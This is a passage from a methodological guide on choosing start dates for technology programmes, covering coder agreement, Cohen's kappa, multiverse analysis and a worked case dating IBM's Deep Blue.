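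### Measuring agreement between two people

Researchers who sort evidence into categories often have two people, known as coders, do it separately and then compare their answers. For start dates, the simplest comparison is the number of years between the two coders' dates for each programme. Suppose two coders date ten programmes. They agree on seven, differ by one year on two, and differ by 14 years on the last. The average gap is 1.6 years, but the last programme needs another look, so the coders should list each gap as well as the average.

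Some of the coders' decisions have no date, such as whether a restart continued an old programme or began a new one. Here the share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who nearly always answer "continued" will often agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

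Suppose the coders judge 20 restarts. Both answer "continued" for 12 and "new" for 3, so they agree on 75%. One coder answered "continued" 15 times in all and the other 14 times. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed on $0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 60\%$. Kappa is therefore $(0.75 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or about 0.38, which is much less reassuring than the 75% agreement.

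The coders should save a copy of their original answers before they discuss their disagreements. If they settle a disagreement by rewording the rule, they have to apply the new wording to every case.

Two coders can also agree and both be wrong, particularly if they rely on the same source. The developers of Deep Blue wrote in a 1995 paper that they had completed an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, in 1991. A later article by one of them listed it under 1992 to 1995. Two coders who read only the later article would agree on a date that the earlier paper contradicts.

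### Reporting every reasonable choice

Step 8 borrows from multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to the method, notes that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. Much the same is true of start dates.

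Cassee and Feldt tested an earlier study that Cassee had worked on. It covered 685 open-source software projects that had adopted continuous integration, tools that automatically build and test each change to a program. The original study found that after adoption, developers discussed each other's code less but changed it just as much during review. The researchers divided the time around each adoption into 24 periods of 30 days and left out the 15 days on either side of the adoption date.

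Cassee and Feldt identified nine such decisions, listed reasonable alternatives for each, and ran all 3,072 resulting analyses. Only six fully matched the published result. In about a third, at least one of the original findings was no longer supported. In another third, at least one result contradicted the original study, and in the remaining third, at least one of the four statistical models could not be fitted. Changing only the length of the periods altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases, while rounding the data differently altered it in 2%.

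Six of the 3,072 analyses fully matched the original study, but that count makes the study look worse than it was, because a full match required agreement on several measures in all four models at once. Around 20% of the analyses matched the findings about discussion, which is higher but still low. Decisions about time mattered most, as they did for METR's trend lines.

A closely related method, specification-curve analysis, arranges the results in order of size and shows which choices produced each one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, include an analysis only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. These conditions carry over to start dates fairly easily:

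- the event marks the beginning of whatever the question is about
- there is good enough evidence to date it
- it is not just another version of a start already on the list

For example, the mathematician Claude Shannon gave a talk on computer chess in 1949 and published it as a paper in 1950. The talk and the paper count as one start event, and listing both would make early dates look better supported than they are.

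An analyst can still bias the result by adding or leaving out options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* recommends having a group choose the set, as a safeguard against selective choices. For a handful of start dates, asking two or three historians would probably be enough.

If ten programmes each have three possible start dates, there are 59,049 combinations, but only three date every programme by the same rule. Those three are the ones to report. Steegen et al. similarly removed inconsistent combinations from their analysis, reducing the number from 180 to 120.

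### Dating Deep Blue

Deep Blue's end event is clear. On 11 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, resigned the last game of a six-game match, which Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½. The developers' accounts give four possible starts.

| Start event | Date | Time to the 1997 win | What the duration measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon publishes his paper on computer chess | 1950 | about 47 years | how long the technology took |
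| Feng-hsiung Hsu begins a chess machine at Carnegie Mellon | 1985 | about 12 years | how long the team took |
| Hsu and Murray Campbell join IBM | 1989 | about 8 years | how long IBM took |
| Kasparov wins the first match against Deep Blue | February 1996 | about 15 months | how long the final improvements took |

Different start dates are easy to mix up. An account of Deep Blue in The Institute (2021), a magazine for engineers, is headed "Five decades in the making", but the story begins in 1985.

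The 47-year figure is a reasonable measure of how long the technology took. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, writes that modern chess programs still follow Shannon's basic design. The computer looks ahead through the possible moves, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. But Shannon had no team trying to beat the world champion, and most of the 47 years were spent on other people's programs. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, write that computers still played like beginners as late as 1966.

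The case for 1985 rests on people and equipment. Hsu worked on the project from that year until the win, and Campbell joined him at Carnegie Mellon. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalled reading about Belle, an earlier chess computer from Bell Laboratories, and then designing a chip to generate chess moves. The chip went into three machines, ChipTest, Deep Thought and Deep Thought 2, and remained in use for about ten years.

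Whether the team had the same goal in 1985 is less certain. Hsu remembered that he and his fellow students discussed a machine a thousand times faster than Belle, and that they all doubted speed alone would beat the world champion. He also remembered deciding to build his machine because it was "one shot at making history". Campbell told Scientific American that Deep Thought was a side project. By the time they named it, however, Hsu and his colleagues thought it could become world champion. The team's 12 years may therefore include two or three before it firmly settled on the goal.

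IBM's own time starts in 1989, when it hired Hsu and Campbell to build a successor to Deep Thought. That October Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions a second. The developers estimated that a machine would have to search at least 150 million a second to play as well as he did. They planned to build an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, and then a new chip. The 1997 machine searched about 200 million positions a second. IBM's eight years leave out the four that Hsu had already spent at Carnegie Mellon. Those four belong in a separate column for inherited work.

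### Was the 1996 match a false start?

Kasparov won the first match 4 to 2, and accounts differ on how much of the machine the team then replaced. In *Grand Challenge in Chip Design*, a review of Hsu's book, Case says IBM's computer was "completely rebuilt". In his 1999 article, Hsu calls the 1997 chip "a major revision" of the 1996 one, which had taken three years to design. Hsu designed both chips, so his description is the better evidence.

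The match was closer than the final score suggests, since the two sides were level after four games. Kasparov then found the computer's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu said the team concluded that Deep Blue had too little chess knowledge. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against it every day, taking back his moves until he found ones that exposed its mistakes. The team built what it learned into the revised chip.

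The defeat was a stage of one programme rather than a false start, because IBM kept the same goal, the same core team and much of the design. The 15 months measure how long the team took to improve a machine that was already close to winning, so they should not be used as a last-restart clock. A newcomer would need a machine of similar strength to match that time.

The newcomer's time is harder to estimate. Someone starting in 1985 could have read Shannon's paper and the published design of Belle, so the repeat-or-buy rule leaves out the years before then. They would have had to design their own chips, which makes 12 years a better guide than IBM's eight. But Hsu's group had little money at first, so a well-funded newcomer might have been quicker. One starting later would also have had better technology. By 1999 Hsu thought a faster chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

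Comparing Deep Blue with Waymo shows why step 4 matters. IBM needed about 8 years and Google nearly 12, counting from when each company took on the work. Deep Blue took about 12 years and Waymo 16½ if we include earlier work by the engineers they hired, which began in 1985 for Deep Blue and with the first DARPA race for Waymo. IBM's project was quicker by either rule, though this does not show which goal was harder. Mixing the rules, by counting Deep Blue from 1985 and Waymo from 2009, would make the two durations almost equal.

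### When the procedure is hard to follow

Some programmes leave no public record of their beginning, or only one written years later. Analysts should prefer records from before the outcome, because people who know how a programme ended may remember its beginning differently. Hsu and colleagues gave 1985 as the start in a paper they wrote two years before the win, so the result could not have influenced that date. The evidence about Hsu's motives is weaker because it comes from an interview 20 years after the events.

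If the records are secret, the analyst can write down the earliest and latest plausible start dates and calculate the duration from each. Sometimes only one limit is available. For example, the total clock for the new Siri should be recorded as "at least 27 months". If Apple later publishes its start date, the analyst adds it without deleting the old entry, as in step 6.

A uniform rule can also misdescribe an unusual case. Suppose the rule dates each programme from its first dedicated budget. The first budget Hsu mentions is about $5,000, which his adviser provided after ChipTest won a computer chess tournament in 1987. Starting there would make the programme between nine and ten years long and leave out the design of the chip that the next three machines depended on.

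The analyst should keep the rule's date for Deep Blue in the main comparison, because allowing exceptions would again let analysts choose dates to suit the result. They should explain the problem with that date in a note and repeat the comparison using 1985. If several programmes need such notes, the rule itself is probably at fault. The analyst should then rewrite it, apply the new version to every case and report how the results changed.

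The last difficulty is that a forecast of "between 15 months and 47 years" is too wide to plan a project around. The analyst can remove most of the width by choosing one question from the table. For an organisation that wants to repeat what Hsu's team did, the relevant figures are 8 and 12 years. Averaging Deep Blue's four durations does not help, because the result, about 17 years, is not the answer to any question in the table.

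Dropping weak candidates also helps. Hsu's article traces the quest for a chess machine to 1769 and the Turk, a supposed automaton with a human player hidden inside. Including 1769 would stretch the range to 228 years, but nobody had yet built a machine that could play.

If a wide range remains, better evidence may narrow it. Steegen et al. examined a reported link between women's fertility and their religious beliefs. In one of the two original studies, only 7 of 120 reasonable analyses supported the link. One answer about relationships could describe either single or committed women, and wording it more clearly would have reduced the 120 analyses to 40. For a start date, the equivalent might be finding a dated funding proposal or defining the goal more precisely.

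Sometimes the remaining range does not affect the decision. A company with funding for five years should not expect to repeat Deep Blue's development in that time, whether the right figure is 8 years or 12. If the company has funding for ten years, the answer depends on whether it can hire a team that has already done the early work, as IBM did. It should find that out before relying on the 8-year figure.
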